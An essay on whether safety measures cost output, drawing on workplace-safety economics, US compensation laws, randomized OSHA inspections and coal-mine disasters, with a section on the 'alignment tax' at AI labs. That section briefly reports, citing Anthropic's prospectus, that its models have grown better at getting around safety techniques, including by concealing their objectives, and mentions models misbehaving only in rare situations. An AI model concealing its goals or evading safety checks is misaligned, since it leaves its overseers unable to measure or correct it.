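# Do Safety and Productivity Conflict? Evidence from Industry and What It Implies for AI Labs

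## The question, and a simple model of when safety pays

Safety measures in industry take money, staff and time that a firm could otherwise put into its product. Researchers in economics and management have long asked whether these measures lower a firm's output, raise it or have no effect, and attempts to show that workplace safety earns a return go back at least to the 1930s. The same question now arises for AI labs, the companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that build the most capable AI models. These labs work to make their models do what people intend. That work might make a model more useful, or it might make it slower, more expensive and later to market.

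Managers, regulators and AI developers give different answers. Managers tend to see safety as an expense they must meet to avoid penalties, according to *Workplace health and safety, business productivity and sustainability* (Gahan, Sievewright and Evans, 2014), a research review for Australia's national safety agency. But Michaels, who ran OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, for more than seven years, calls worker safety and operational excellence "inseparable" in *How Workplace Safety Improves Performance* (2024). His main example is the aluminium producer Alcoa, where Paul O'Neill became chief executive in 1987 and set a target of zero injuries. To reach it, managers had to understand and tightly control the production process, and Michaels reports that costs fell while quality and productivity rose.

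Anthropic's position is more awkward. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, public since October 2026, the company says its success depends largely on having the best models. It adds that their capabilities may then outpace its ability to build matching safety measures, as Mills reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026).

Some of this disagreement is about whose costs and benefits to count. Gahan and colleagues separate the business case for safety (the firm gets back more than it spends) from the public-good case (the benefits exceed the costs, whoever receives them). A measure that loses money for the firm can still be well worth it for the country.

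### Output, trade-offs and slack

Output is what a firm produces, measured by quantity or value. Productivity is output relative to inputs. Most safety studies use labour productivity, which is output per worker or per hour, while total factor productivity also counts machines, materials and other inputs. The choice of measure can change whether safety and productivity appear to conflict. A rule that puts a second worker at every machine lowers labour productivity even if each machine produces as much as before. An expensive automatic guard might raise output per hour but reduce the firm's output per dollar spent.

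A safety measure that reduces harm involves a trade-off if it also reduces output or raises the cost of producing it, and complements productivity if it raises output or lowers that cost. Many measures do some of both, and for those the relevant figure is the net effect on the firm's accounts before counting any accidents.

Slack is waste or poor management inside a firm, and removing it can improve both safety and output. According to Michaels, Alcoa had a lot of slack, and the injury target gave managers a reason to look for it. A firm with no slack left has to give something up for each further gain in safety.

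The marginal cost of safety is the cost of the next small gain in safety, rather than the total cost so far. A company's safety programme can have paid for itself overall even though the next addition to it might lose money.

### The profit model

A one-line model is enough to put these terms to work:

profit = p·y(s) − c·s − φ·H(s)

Here s is the firm's safety effort, y(s) is its output at that level of effort, p is the price of the product and c is the cost of a unit of effort. H(s) is expected harm, or the probability of each possible accident times the damage it would do, added up over all possible accidents. More effort lowers H. The share of harm borne, φ (phi), is the fraction of the damage, from 0 to 1, that the firm itself bears through lost revenue, compensation, fines or damage to its reputation.

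Suppose the firm considers one more unit of safety effort, which costs c, changes output by Δy and averts harm ΔH. The firm gains if p·Δy + φ·ΔH is greater than c. Society gains if p·Δy + ΔH is greater than c, because it makes no difference to society who pays for the damage. These two conditions define three zones.

| Zone | Condition |
|---|---|
| Safety pays through output alone | p·Δy > c |
| Safety pays only because the firm bears harm | p·Δy < c < p·Δy + φ·ΔH |
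| Safety benefits society but not the firm | p·Δy + φ·ΔH < c < p·Δy + ΔH |

If c is higher still, the measure costs more than it is worth to everyone together.

A hypothetical safety measure costs $100,000, adds $30,000 of output and averts $200,000 of expected harm. The added output covers all but $70,000 of the cost, so the measure pays only if φ, the firm's share of the harm, exceeds 70,000 / 200,000, or 35%. Society gains $130,000 whatever φ is. A firm that bears half the harm gains $30,000, but one that bears a tenth loses $50,000 and would decline the measure if it considered only profit.

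For ordinary workplace injury and illness, 35% seems to be a high bar. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) puts the total cost for 2024/25 at £24.6 billion, including a money value for pain and lost life. Employers bore £4.6 billion of that, about 19%, while individuals bore £14.5 billion and the government £5.4 billion. At 19%, the firm in the example loses roughly $33,000. Gahan and colleagues cite an Australian estimate for 2008–9 in which employers bore just 5%. Both shares are well below 35%, but they are averages over every kind of injury and illness, and the two agencies may not count the same things, so we can't assume that either applies to a particular machine guard.

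Economists who study law have explained why φ is less than 1. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) sets out the standard model, in which a firm chooses the level of care that minimises the cost of care plus the damages it expects to pay. If the firm pays for all the harm it causes, the level of care that is best for it is also best for society. If it pays only some of the time, say because victims cannot trace pollution to its source, its incentive to take care shrinks in proportion. Courts could correct this by raising damages, so that a firm that pays in one case out of four would owe four times the harm. Fines can also be small next to the damage. After four workers died in a chemical release at a DuPont plant in LaPorte, Texas, OSHA fined the company $273,000, which Michaels describes as a high penalty for OSHA but not for DuPont.

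Markets can push φ back up even without courts. Shavell points out that customers who understand a product's dangers will pay less for it, and dangerous jobs typically carry a wage premium. But these market pressures don't account for harm to strangers who live downwind, because they have no price or wage to bargain over.

The gap is widest for tail risk, meaning harm that is very unlikely in any year but very large when it comes. A firm cannot pay out more than it has, a limit that Shavell and other economists call the judgment-proof problem. A company worth $50 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay for at most 5% of it, however strict the law. Insurance may not cover the rest. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic tells investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole industry, may have the capacity to cover a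 catastrophic AI incident. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else. A prospectus is written for investors, who want to know about φ·H, the part of the harm that the firm bears, so one would expect it to say little about the rest of H, which falls on other people.

Tail risk is also hard to see in the usual statistics. Michaels recalls that BP executives were aboard the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig on the day it exploded in 2010 to give the crew an award for its low injury rate. A safety measure can reduce everyday injuries and their costs without reducing the largest term in H.

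### When one firm pays and its rivals do not

So far the price p has stayed fixed, but it depends on what other firms do. At a fixed price, the firm that bears 19% of the harm loses about $33,000 on the measure. If a law makes every producer adopt the measure, they all face the same extra cost, so the market price tends to rise and customers pay part of the cost. If the higher price brings in an extra $33,000, the firm is no worse off. If the firm adopts the measure alone, competition from its rivals keeps the price where it was, and the firm can either absorb the loss or charge more and lose customers.

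So even if every firm in an industry could accept a safety measure, there may be none willing to adopt it first. An accident at a careless firm can also hurt careful ones by causing public fear or new rules. A careful firm therefore pays for its own safety and still bears some of its rivals' risk.

### Why safe firms are often productive firms

Safe firms also tend to be productive, and advocates of the view that safety pays often cite this correlation. It is weak evidence for their view, because good management raises both safety and productivity.

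An invented example shows the problem. Well-run plants can make 120 units an hour and badly run plants can make 100. A safety programme lowers output by 5 units an hour at any plant that adopts it. The well-run plants adopt it and the others don't. A researcher who compares them finds safe plants making 115 units and unsafe plants making 100, and reports that safe plants are 15% more productive, even though the programme lowered output at every one of them.

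The Institute for Work & Health's *Employers that focus on both operations and safety* (2016) describes a study of 198 Ontario manufacturers. Researchers asked the operations manager and the safety manager at each plant about its practices, such as defining tasks clearly and monitoring risks. Plants that scored high with both managers did as well on cost, quality and delivery as plants that put operations first, and had no more lost-time injury claims than plants that put safety first. The researchers saw no sign of a trade-off, nor any sign that safety boosted operations. But the practices they measured are more or less what people mean by good management, so good management may explain both results. The operational results also came from a survey question about how each plant compared with its competitors. The study is decent evidence that a plant can be good at both, but it doesn't show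 how spending more on safety would affect a plant's output.

Gahan and colleagues raise the same worry about the wider literature, and add others. Successful firms may have more money to spend on safety, so success could be causing safety rather than the reverse. Studies that find no benefit are less likely to be published. One analysis they cite, of 51 studies of workplace health programmes, found that the better-designed studies reported smaller returns. Gahan and colleagues conclude that the association is solid but its cause is unresolved.

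An experiment avoids the confound because chance decides which firms get the safety measure. *Collaboration, Workplace Practice Adoption, and Performance* (Brahm, Lafortune and colleagues, 2026) reports one with 12,761 Chilean firms of up to 50 workers. Managers in the treatment group received a letter about teamwork on safety and pamphlets to share with their staff about the firm's main risks and how to reduce them. Accidents per worker fell by 15% relative to the control group, and the firms did not hire more workers to achieve this. The trial shows that many firms had slack, since a letter and some pamphlets were enough to produce a lasting drop in accidents. This does not establish that safety raised productivity, because headcount is not a measure of output.

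The gains came mostly in firms that already had some of the safety practices but not all of them. The researchers suggest that firms with few practices had to put expensive basics in place first, and that firms with most of them had little left to fix. If that is right, the marginal cost of safety does not simply rise with each added practice. The effect was also stronger where firms had fewer competitors, possibly because strong competition makes it harder for managers and workers to rely on each other. These comparisons between groups of firms were exploratory and deserve less weight than the 15% figure.

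### Alignment taxes and windfalls

In AI, the counterpart of much of this safety effort is alignment, the work of making a model do what its developers and users intend, without deception or harm. The alignment tax is the performance, money or time a developer gives up by making a model aligned instead of building an unaligned one. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on a forum popular with alignment researchers, describes the two extremes. If there is no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned model. At the maximum tax, alignment removes all of the model's performance, so developers must choose between an unaligned system and none.

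Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, split the tax into three in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post from the period just after ChatGPT's release. A performance tax is a loss of ability: the aligned model does worse at some task than the unaligned one. Leike proposes measuring it by how much extra computing power the aligned model needs, when it runs, to catch up. If it must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. (He puts the tax at 40% for a model that needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks. By his own definition it should be 30%, since the model would have had to produce one of the four anyway.)

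A development tax is the cost of alignment work, including researchers' time, computing and pay for the people who rate the model's answers. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, Leike guessed that this tax was 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3, the model underneath. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay alignment work adds before release. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions took about nine months, but the same process took about three by the time Leike wrote. These figures are old, but the categories still fit the profit model. A performance tax lowers y, a development tax is part of c·s, and a delay postpones revenue.

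Leike thought that in a competitive market, losing even 10% of a model's performance to make it safer might be prohibitive, because business customers can easily switch models. His example is DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator that launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted. He concedes that the products differed in other ways, so the safeguards may not explain the difference in adoption. The comparison between safe and unsafe plants has the same problem.

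He argues that a lab can bear a far larger tax when it has no market to lose. Suppose a lab uses AI for alignment research, and the computing would cost 1% of a new model's development budget. A 1,000% tax would raise that to 11%, which the lab could still afford. The tax therefore matters largely because labs compete. Economists have modeled this competition as a race in which each developer gains from finishing first and all share the risk of disaster.

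According to the EA Forum's entry on the term, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, distinguishes two responses. One is to get developers to pay the tax, through persuasion or coordination. The other is to reduce the tax through technical work.

If the tax falls below zero, alignment pays for itself. An alignment windfall is an investment that a company expects to help with alignment and also to raise its profits, typically within a year. It belongs in the zone where safety pays through output alone. For example, a company that sells a research assistant to scientists has a commercial reason to make its answers truthful and its reasoning easy to check. Training on human feedback has raised some test scores and lowered others. But if alignment depends on windfalls, companies will pick the alignment work that sells. A method for catching a model that misbehaves only in rare situations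 would win few customers within a year.

The tax can also change as models improve. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt has proposed treating it as a function of capability. At each level of capability, the tax is the total developers must have spent on safety to keep the risk acceptable, as a share of what they have spent on capability. Engineers can solve some problems once and then apply the solution cheaply, as they did with error-correcting codes for noisy signals. If such a solution costs $1 billion, the tax is 10% when developers have spent $10 billion on capability and 1% when they have spent $100 billion. Other problems, like computer security, grow with the technology and require continual spending. For some technologies, the tax rises to a peak and then falls. Cotton-Barratt guesses that the peak for AI comes when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, meaning somewhat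 beyond human ability.

On that view, a low alignment tax on today's models is weak evidence about the tax on their successors. One reason to expect the tax to rise is that, as Anthropic tells investors, its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Nolan reports that the company warns its ability to measure alignment may decline as a result.

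## Compensation laws and random safety inspections in the United States

Before about 1910, American employers paid for very little of the harm that accidents did to their workers. An injured worker had to sue and prove negligence, and even then the employer owed nothing if the worker was partly at fault, a fellow employee had caused the accident, or the danger was a normal risk of the job. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*, estimate that the family of a man killed at work received only about half a year of his earnings on average, including the many families who got nothing.

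Governments later made hazards more expensive for employers. Compensation laws made firms pay for injuries no matter who was at fault, and inspectors could fine a firm for a hazard before it injured anyone.

### The price of an accident

States had passed safety rules for mines and factories since 1869 (Fishback, *The Irony of Reform*, 2006), but they typically had fewer than one inspector for every thousand workshops. Liability law put more pressure on employers. A federal law of 1908 took away most of the railroads' legal defences, and the cost to a railroad of a worker's death rose from perhaps $200 to $2,000, according to Mark Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States* (2001). Between 1911 and 1921, more than forty states passed workers' compensation laws, under which the employer owed a fixed payment for almost any injury on the job and the worker gave up the right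 to sue for more.

New Jersey's law, which many states copied, gave a widow with two children 45% of her husband's wage for up to 300 weeks. Fishback and Kantor value those payments at about two and a half years of his income, at a 5% discount rate. At the same rate, 25 more years of work would have been worth about 14 years' income. So the employer's share of the lost earnings rose from roughly 4% to 18%. The law therefore greatly increased φ, the share of harm that the firm bears, but the family still bore most of the loss.

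The compensation laws raised employers' costs. In Wisconsin, payments to injured workers rose from about 25 cents per $100 of wages in 1906 to 82 cents in 1913. Firms passed much of the cost on to their workers through lower wages. In coal mining, hourly earnings fell by about 1.7 cents for every extra cent of benefits a miner could expect, which was roughly what the insurance cost his employer. But wages in the unionised building trades barely changed. One employer in Washington state had predicted in 1911 that any new charge would come out of wages, because the state's firms had to compete with those in Oregon, Idaho and California.

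The wage cuts probably did not remove large firms' incentive to prevent accidents. Wages responded to the law across a whole state, while a large firm's insurance bill depended partly on its own accidents, so the firm could still save money by having fewer of them. Aldrich notes that small firms paid essentially the same premium whatever their accident rate, and the laws had little effect on them.

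### What happened in steel

In the year to June 1907, 195 people died in the steel mills of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, according to *Someone has to get hurt, occasionally*, a Roots of Progress essay on how factories became safer. One was a teenager who tended a trough of red-hot pipes. The mill fitted a guard plate after a pipe killed him.

Once accidents cost more, large companies set up safety departments and hired engineers to run them. The engineers fenced off moving parts and invented locks that kept a machine from starting without its guard. They also rebuilt blast furnaces so that molten metal could not break out. Insurers, who now paid for many of the accidents, inspected factories themselves. Aldrich gives these rates for the steel industry, per million hours worked:

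| Period | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|
| 1910–13 | 0.40 | 44.1 |
| 1937–39 | 0.13 | 11.7 |

Deaths fell by about two-thirds and injuries by nearly three-quarters. Aldrich credits the rise in accident costs with starting the decline, but the laws can't have caused all of it. The Roots of Progress gives a steel injury rate of 80.8 for 1907. That figure may cover a different set of mills, but if it is comparable with Aldrich's, the rate had nearly halved before Pennsylvania's compensation law took effect in 1916. US Steel and the chemical company DuPont had started safety programmes before the laws, partly because big firms had the most to lose from bad publicity.

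Injuries also fell because fewer workers were new to the job. At one steel company, people in their first month had twelve times the average accident rate. Electric motors helped too, by replacing the belts and shafts that used to catch hands and clothing. After allowing for lower turnover and shorter hours, Aldrich estimates that safety equipment and practices cut American injury rates by 3.7% a year from 1926 to 1945, or about half in total.

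Comparisons between states test the laws more directly. The economist James Chelius looked at deaths from machinery in 26 states between 1900 and 1940 and found that both stricter liability and workers' compensation reduced them. When David Buffum reanalysed the data with more control variables, the effect of compensation shrank in some versions until he could not distinguish it from zero. The evidence that the laws made factories safer is decent, but weaker than it looks from the steel figures.

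None of these figures measure what the steel companies gave up in output. In a few cases from the period, safety and output clearly rose together. Electrification let managers arrange machines in the order that materials moved through the factory, which reduced handling and made the work both faster and safer. On the railroads, automatic couplers meant that men no longer had to step between moving freight cars to join them. Railroads began fitting couplers and air brakes after 1888 because they raised productivity, so when Congress made them compulsory in 1893, it reinforced a choice the railroads were already making. Coupling deaths fell from 1.73 per thousand trainmen in 1889 to 0.78 in 1901.

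### Why more coal miners died

In coal mining, the new laws seem to have made work more dangerous. Fishback studied death rates in the 23 leading coal states from 1903 to 1930, controlling for the price of coal, strikes, coal-cutting machines and state mining rules. Death rates were 20% higher where a state had tightened employers' liability and 28% higher where it had a compensation law. The 20% increase meant one extra death a year for every 965 miners. Buffum, using a slightly different sample, found increases of 25% and 19%.

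Fishback and Kantor explain this by how miners worked. Most of the men who dug and loaded coal were paid by the ton and worked in separate rooms, often far from any supervisor. A miner who stopped to prop up the roof before he finished loading his car earned less that day. Under the old law he had a good reason to stop, because a court might blame him for a roof fall and leave him with nothing. Once the compensation laws meant he could expect a payment even if he was at fault, he had less to lose by working faster and taking more risks.

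Mine owners also had a new reason to prevent roof falls, but no cheap way to do it. A factory foreman could check on sixty workers in about two hours, while a mine foreman needed a whole day to walk to that many. And unlike a handguard bolted to a saw, a mine roof changes as the miner digs. Owners did add first-aid teams and safety training, which lowered their premiums, but they apparently found it cheaper to pay the claims for roof falls than to hire enough supervisors to prevent them.

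In the profit model, expected harm H depended only on the firm's effort, but in a mine it also depends on the workers' care. A law that raises the firm's share of the harm lowers the workers' share, so total harm falls only if the firm's extra care prevents more harm than the workers' reduced care adds. Liability laws for AI could have the same problem wherever users can prevent a harm more easily than developers can.

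There are reasons to doubt the explanation. Mines may have reported deaths more fully after the laws passed, and Fishback and Kantor can't rule that out. It also seems odd that compensation would lead miners to risk death, since a miner who died could not collect it. They answer that the same shortcut could cause anything from a sprained ankle to a death, so a miner who took more chances with minor injuries also ran a greater risk of being killed.

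They also argue that miners were "certainly not" worse off, because the men had chosen to trade safety for higher earnings. This claim is too strong because it assumes that miners judged the risk of a roof fall about right, and death rates cannot show whether they did.

### Random inspections in California

When Congress created OSHA in 1970, liability and insurance had already been raising the cost of accidents for sixty years. The economists Kniesner and Leeth find little evidence that the agency has reduced accidents, and they credit lawsuits, compensation insurance and public research with keeping injuries low. Their view is hard to test with ordinary data because inspectors tend to go where something has just gone wrong. Inspections can look harmful because the inspected workplaces have high injury rates, and they can look effective because those rates tend to fall after a bad year anyway.

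From 1996 to 2006, California's safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 uninspected ones, each in the same industry and region as an inspected workplace and with a similar number of employees. The study counted injuries from compensation claims instead of the logs that firms keep for inspectors. Inspections often lead firms to keep better logs, which would have made injuries appear to rise.

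Relative to the controls, the inspected firms had 9.4% fewer annual injuries and 26% lower compensation claim costs. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 2% to 16% for injuries and from 8% to 40% for costs. These are conversions, because the paper appears to print the intervals on a logarithmic scale. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that would capture the true effect in about 95 of 100 repeated studies, and it is a fair guide to which effects are compatible with the data.

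Levine (2012) told Congress that the study was a randomised trial, the "gold standard" of evidence, but a US Department of Labor review rated the evidence "moderate". The inspecting agency picked the inspected firms at random, but the researchers did not know the full list it had picked from, so they built a control group by matching. Some controls may have been firms that the agency selected but never visited. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which is reassuring but not equivalent to choosing both groups at random.

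Levine also estimated what employers saved. Compensation costs averaged $25,253 a year at these firms, so a 26% cut is worth about $6,600 a year, or $33,000 over five years. His headline figure of $98,000 to $197,000 per inspection relies on an insurer's survey in which just over half of the executives thought that each dollar of direct injury costs led to another two to five dollars in indirect costs, such as lost production and retraining. The $33,000 figure is firmer because it doesn't depend on those opinions. Neither figure subtracts what the firms spent on fixing the hazards.

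### Two estimates from one federal lottery

A larger test came from OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting programme, which ran from 1999 to 2014. Every year the agency listed the workplaces with the highest injury rates in hazardous industries. Each local office entered how many it could visit, and if it could not visit them all, software randomly chose which ones to inspect.

The same three researchers studied 13,251 workplaces that went through this lottery between 2001 and 2010. They had registered their methods in advance, which makes it harder to pick whichever analysis gives the best result. Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, reports that serious injuries (those that keep someone off work) fell by 3% at workplaces chosen for inspection. The p-value was 0.07, so if inspections did nothing, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. But the published article,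 *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9%, or 2.4 injuries over five years.

Most of the difference arises because the two figures compare different things. The 3% is the effect of being chosen by lottery for inspection, but some chosen workplaces were never inspected and some of the others were. In the article's online appendix, Johnson and colleagues put the effect of being chosen at 3.5% and report that, after four years, inspectors had visited 78% of the chosen workplaces and 28% of the others, many of which had been chosen in later lotteries.

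Suppose an inspection cuts serious injuries by 7%. Injuries then fall by 78% of that, or about 5.5%, in the chosen group, and by 28% of it, or about 2%, in the other group. The gap between the groups is 3.5%, half the effect of an inspection. The remaining difference, between 7% and 9%, presumably comes from how the published model treats timing, since inspectors had reached only 18% of the chosen workplaces by the end of the first calendar year.

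Arnold Ventures gives a middle estimate of a 4% reduction in injuries, or 0.8 injuries prevented per inspection. This estimate corrects for workplaces that were chosen for inspection but never visited, but not for inspections in the control group, so it is probably too low. It also covers four years, while the published count covers five.

The 9% is the better estimate of what an inspection does, and *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024) notes that it is close to the 9.4% from California. But it is no more certain than the 3%. The 3.5% effect has a standard error of 1.7 points, so its 95% interval runs from just above zero to nearly 7%. Doubling the estimate to allow for the blurred groups also doubles the interval, so the effect of one inspection could be anything from almost nothing to about 14%. The result went from p = 0.07 to just passing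 the usual 0.05 threshold with modest changes to the analysis, and I would not read much into that.

An earlier study for the US Department of Labor, *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (2016), found no statistically significant effects from the same programme. According to its summary, the programme may still have had effects, but any effect is unlikely to lie outside the confidence intervals.

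It's less clear why inspections work. If firms were responding to the expected cost of a fine, a higher risk of inspection should have been enough to make them safer. Johnson and colleagues compared workplaces just above and just below the injury-rate cutoff for OSHA's inspection list. Being above it raised the chance of an inspection by about 30 percentage points, but the workplaces that were not inspected had no fewer injuries afterwards. Managers may not have known they were at risk, though, because the cutoff usually changed from year to year and OSHA did not tell them they were on the list.

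The visit itself seems to have mattered more. In *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2017) found that an inspection at one site reduced the serious injury rate at the same company's other sites by 2.2% over the next four years, but they detected no effect on neighbouring firms. Head office may have learned something useful and passed it on, which would be a sign of slack, or it may have worried about heavier penalties for repeat violations.

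### What "no detectable" loss leaves open

The title of the California paper promises "no detectable job loss", and it's easy to read that as "no loss". Levine's testimony to Congress gives the estimates for growth at the inspected firms relative to the controls:

| Outcome | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Payroll | +0.5% | −2% to +3% |
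| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

The data are hard to reconcile with a loss of more than about half a percent of jobs, which is evidence against the claim that inspections kill jobs. The payroll estimate is nearly as precise. The estimate for sales, the closest measure of output here, is imprecise. The data are equally compatible with an inspection reducing a firm's sales by 8% and with one increasing them by 8%.

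The width of that interval matters because the savings are small. Levine's figures imply an average payroll of around $2.3 million a year, and a firm's sales normally exceed its payroll. An 8.4% fall in sales would therefore cost a firm at least $190,000 a year, against about $6,600 a year saved on compensation claims. Only part of the lost sales would be lost profit, but we still can't tell from the study whether the average inspection paid for itself.

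The study can't settle the effect on productivity either, since neither the 2.7% increase in workers nor the 0.2% increase in sales is statistically significant. Together, these estimates would mean that sales per worker fell by about 2.4%. A firm that hired extra people to work more safely would show the same pattern.

By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the controls. These are only about 18 and 23 firms, so a modest rise in closures would be hard to detect in a study of this size.

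For the federal programme, Arnold Ventures reports no significant effects on sales, employment or survival. Johnson and colleagues had planned to cover business outcomes in the published article but left them out. *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (Conversable Economist, 2024) quotes the article as valuing the injuries avoided by each inspection at about $125,000, roughly 35 times what the inspection cost OSHA. That ratio excludes the cost to the employer, which is needed to tell whether safety and output conflict.

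The economist Wayne Gray reached a much more negative conclusion in an older study, *The Cost of Regulation* (1987). He compared manufacturing industries and found that productivity growth slowed more in the 1970s in industries that OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency regulated more heavily. He attributed about 30% of the slowdown in manufacturing to the two agencies.

Gray's result and the California result can both be right. Gray measured productivity directly, and his estimate includes the cost of rules that firms followed without being inspected. The California study measured the effect of one more inspection on firms that already had to follow the rules, and Levine acknowledges that it leaves out the cost of rules that firms obey anyway. A firm that spent heavily on guards and ventilation in 1975 might have had little left to buy when an inspector came in 2000. The California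 study could also have missed a small loss. A drag of half a percent a year would add up to about 2.5% over five years, which is well inside the study's confidence interval for sales.

Heavy regulation was not randomly assigned to the industries Gray studied, a problem the inspection studies mostly avoid. Industries that polluted a lot also tended to use a lot of energy, and the price of oil rose sharply in 1973 and again in 1979, so higher energy costs may have caused some of the slowdown he attributed to regulators. Productivity statistics also count the cost of a dust filter but don't count healthier lungs as output.

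An average effect near zero can also result from gains at some firms and losses at others. *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement* (Watson, 2025) used confidential census records to compare plants that OSHA fined after surprise inspections with similar plants that it inspected but did not fine. Where the fine was under $100 per worker, employment rose by about 5% and the chance of closure fell from roughly 1% to 0.5%. Where the fine was higher, employment fell by about 1% and the chance of closure rose by 70%.

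Watson's explanation is that small fines tend to go with hazards that are cheap to fix, and that managers had sometimes overlooked a repair that would have paid for itself. Protecting workers from lead, for instance, often only requires laundering their clothes, and the average fine for a lead violation is $12 per worker. Protecting them from methylene chloride, a solvent used in construction, requires air filters and medical checks, and the average fine is $6,500 per worker. In the profit model, higher output alone could cover the cost of complying with the lead rule, while the solvent rule may benefit society at the firm's expense.

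However, the fines were not randomly assigned. Watson matched plants on recorded characteristics and checked that they had followed similar trends before the inspection. But a plant with expensive hazards might have neglected them because it was already short of money, in which case some of those closures would have happened without the fine.

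## Underground coal mines: safety against tons per hour

Sales are a rough guide to what a factory makes, and the California inspection study could not rule out a loss or a gain of 8%. Coal mines in the United States are easier to study because each one sells a single product by weight and must report its tons, hours worked and injuries to the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA). MSHA also inspects each underground mine at least four times a year and records the violations. Researchers can compare a mine's tons per hour with its accidents per hour in each quarter.

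Underground mines became safer between 2000 and 2014, but they also produced fewer tons per hour. Safety measures may have reduced output, but the remaining coal may also have been harder to dig. Comparing safe mines with dangerous ones doesn't show whether safety reduces output, because good managers or an easy seam can make a mine both safe and productive. A better test needs an event that makes owners care more about safety without changing the coal they mine.

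### A disaster at another mine

*Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015 working paper, last revised in 2018) uses mine disasters as that event. Five accidents at American underground coal mines between 2001 and 2010 killed at least five people each, 68 in total. The researchers excluded those five mines, where physical damage would have affected output, and studied the other mines in the same state as each disaster.

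A disaster gives the owners of those mines new reasons to fear an accident. After an explosion killed 29 miners at Upper Big Branch in West Virginia in 2010, President Obama called for the owners to answer for their decisions, and prosecutors later charged the chief executive of Massey Energy. The fear seems mostly local. Google searches for "mining accident" in Utah peaked when a mine collapsed there in 2007, and disasters in other states had little effect on them.

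The paper's model divides a mine's workforce into people who dig coal and people who prevent accidents. The mine adds safety workers until the last one costs as much as the accidents that worker prevents. If accidents become more expensive for the owner (a higher φ in the profit model), the mine moves labour from digging to safety, which reduces both accidents and tons per hour.

Nobody can observe how much more an owner fears an accident after a disaster, but the method doesn't require it. Let Y be tons per hour, A the accident rate and k the cost of an accident to the mine. Then

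ΔY/ΔA = (ΔY/Δk) / (ΔA/Δk)

and the unknown Δk cancels. The ratio of the two observed changes gives the output that a mine loses for each accident it avoids. The answer could also have come out the other way. If mines had enough slack, a scare would have made them safer at no cost in coal.

It did cost them coal. These are the changes in the second year after a disaster:

| Outcome | Usual average | Change |
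|---|---|---|
| Tons per worker-hour | 3.1 | −11% |
| Minor accidents per million hours | 45 | −18% |
| Deaths per million hours | 0.3 | −80% |
| Coal-mining managers in the state | 600 | +41% |

"Minor" covers any injury short of death or permanent disability, so it includes some that keep a miner at home for weeks. The figure for managers comes from census surveys and is rougher than the others. It is 41% in the paper's introduction but 46%, or 280 extra managers per state, in the results section. Either way, mines appear to have hired supervisors rather than simply telling miners to work more slowly. MSHA did not increase inspections at these mines, so the owners were apparently reacting to what a future accident might cost them.

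### Was the extra safety worth it?

To compare lives with coal, Gowrisankaran and colleagues used the value of a statistical life, which economists usually estimate from the extra pay that people accept for dangerous work. If 10,000 workers each accept $650 a year for an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they accept $6.5 million for one expected death. A review of American studies put the value between $4 million and $9 million, and Gowrisankaran and colleagues used the midpoint, $6.5 million.

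The calculation is per hour worked:

- **Deaths:** 0.26 fewer per million hours, at $6.5 million each, is worth $1.69.
- **Minor accidents:** 7.93 fewer per million hours, at $30,000 each, is worth $0.24.
- **Lost output:** a mine that gets 10.8% less coal per hour needs 12.1% more hours to dig the same amount. At $40 an hour for wages and benefits, that costs $4.84.

The safety benefits are worth $1.93, and the lost output costs 2.51 times as much. If mines could not hire the extra workers and sold less coal instead, the loss would be $16.75 per hour.

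The conclusion depends on the value placed on a life. To break even, the avoided deaths would have to be worth $4.84 − $0.24 = $4.60 per hour. Dividing that by 0.26 avoided deaths per million hours gives about $17.7 million per life, nearly twice the top of the review's range. However, the range assumes that workers know the risks they accept and can find safer jobs elsewhere. A miner in a county with one large employer may accept a dangerous job for very little extra pay, in which case the value of his life estimated from wage data would be too low.

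The estimate for deaths is the weakest part of the calculation. The 80% drop is relative to quarters more than two years away from any disaster, but the death rate at these mines was already low before the disasters happened. Averaged over the two years before, it was about 0.29 per million hours below normal. In the second year afterwards it was 0.24 below. On those figures, deaths did not fall after the disasters at all. Gowrisankaran and colleagues accept that the true effect is probably smaller than their estimate. If it were zero, the only measured benefit would be the $0.24 from minor accidents, and the ratio would be about 20 instead of 2.51. (Their calculation also uses 0.26 fewer deaths where their results average 0.24. With 0.24, the ratio is 2.7 and the break-even value is about $19 million.)

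Tons per hour had been close to normal before the disasters, so the evidence for the loss of output is stronger than the evidence for lives saved.

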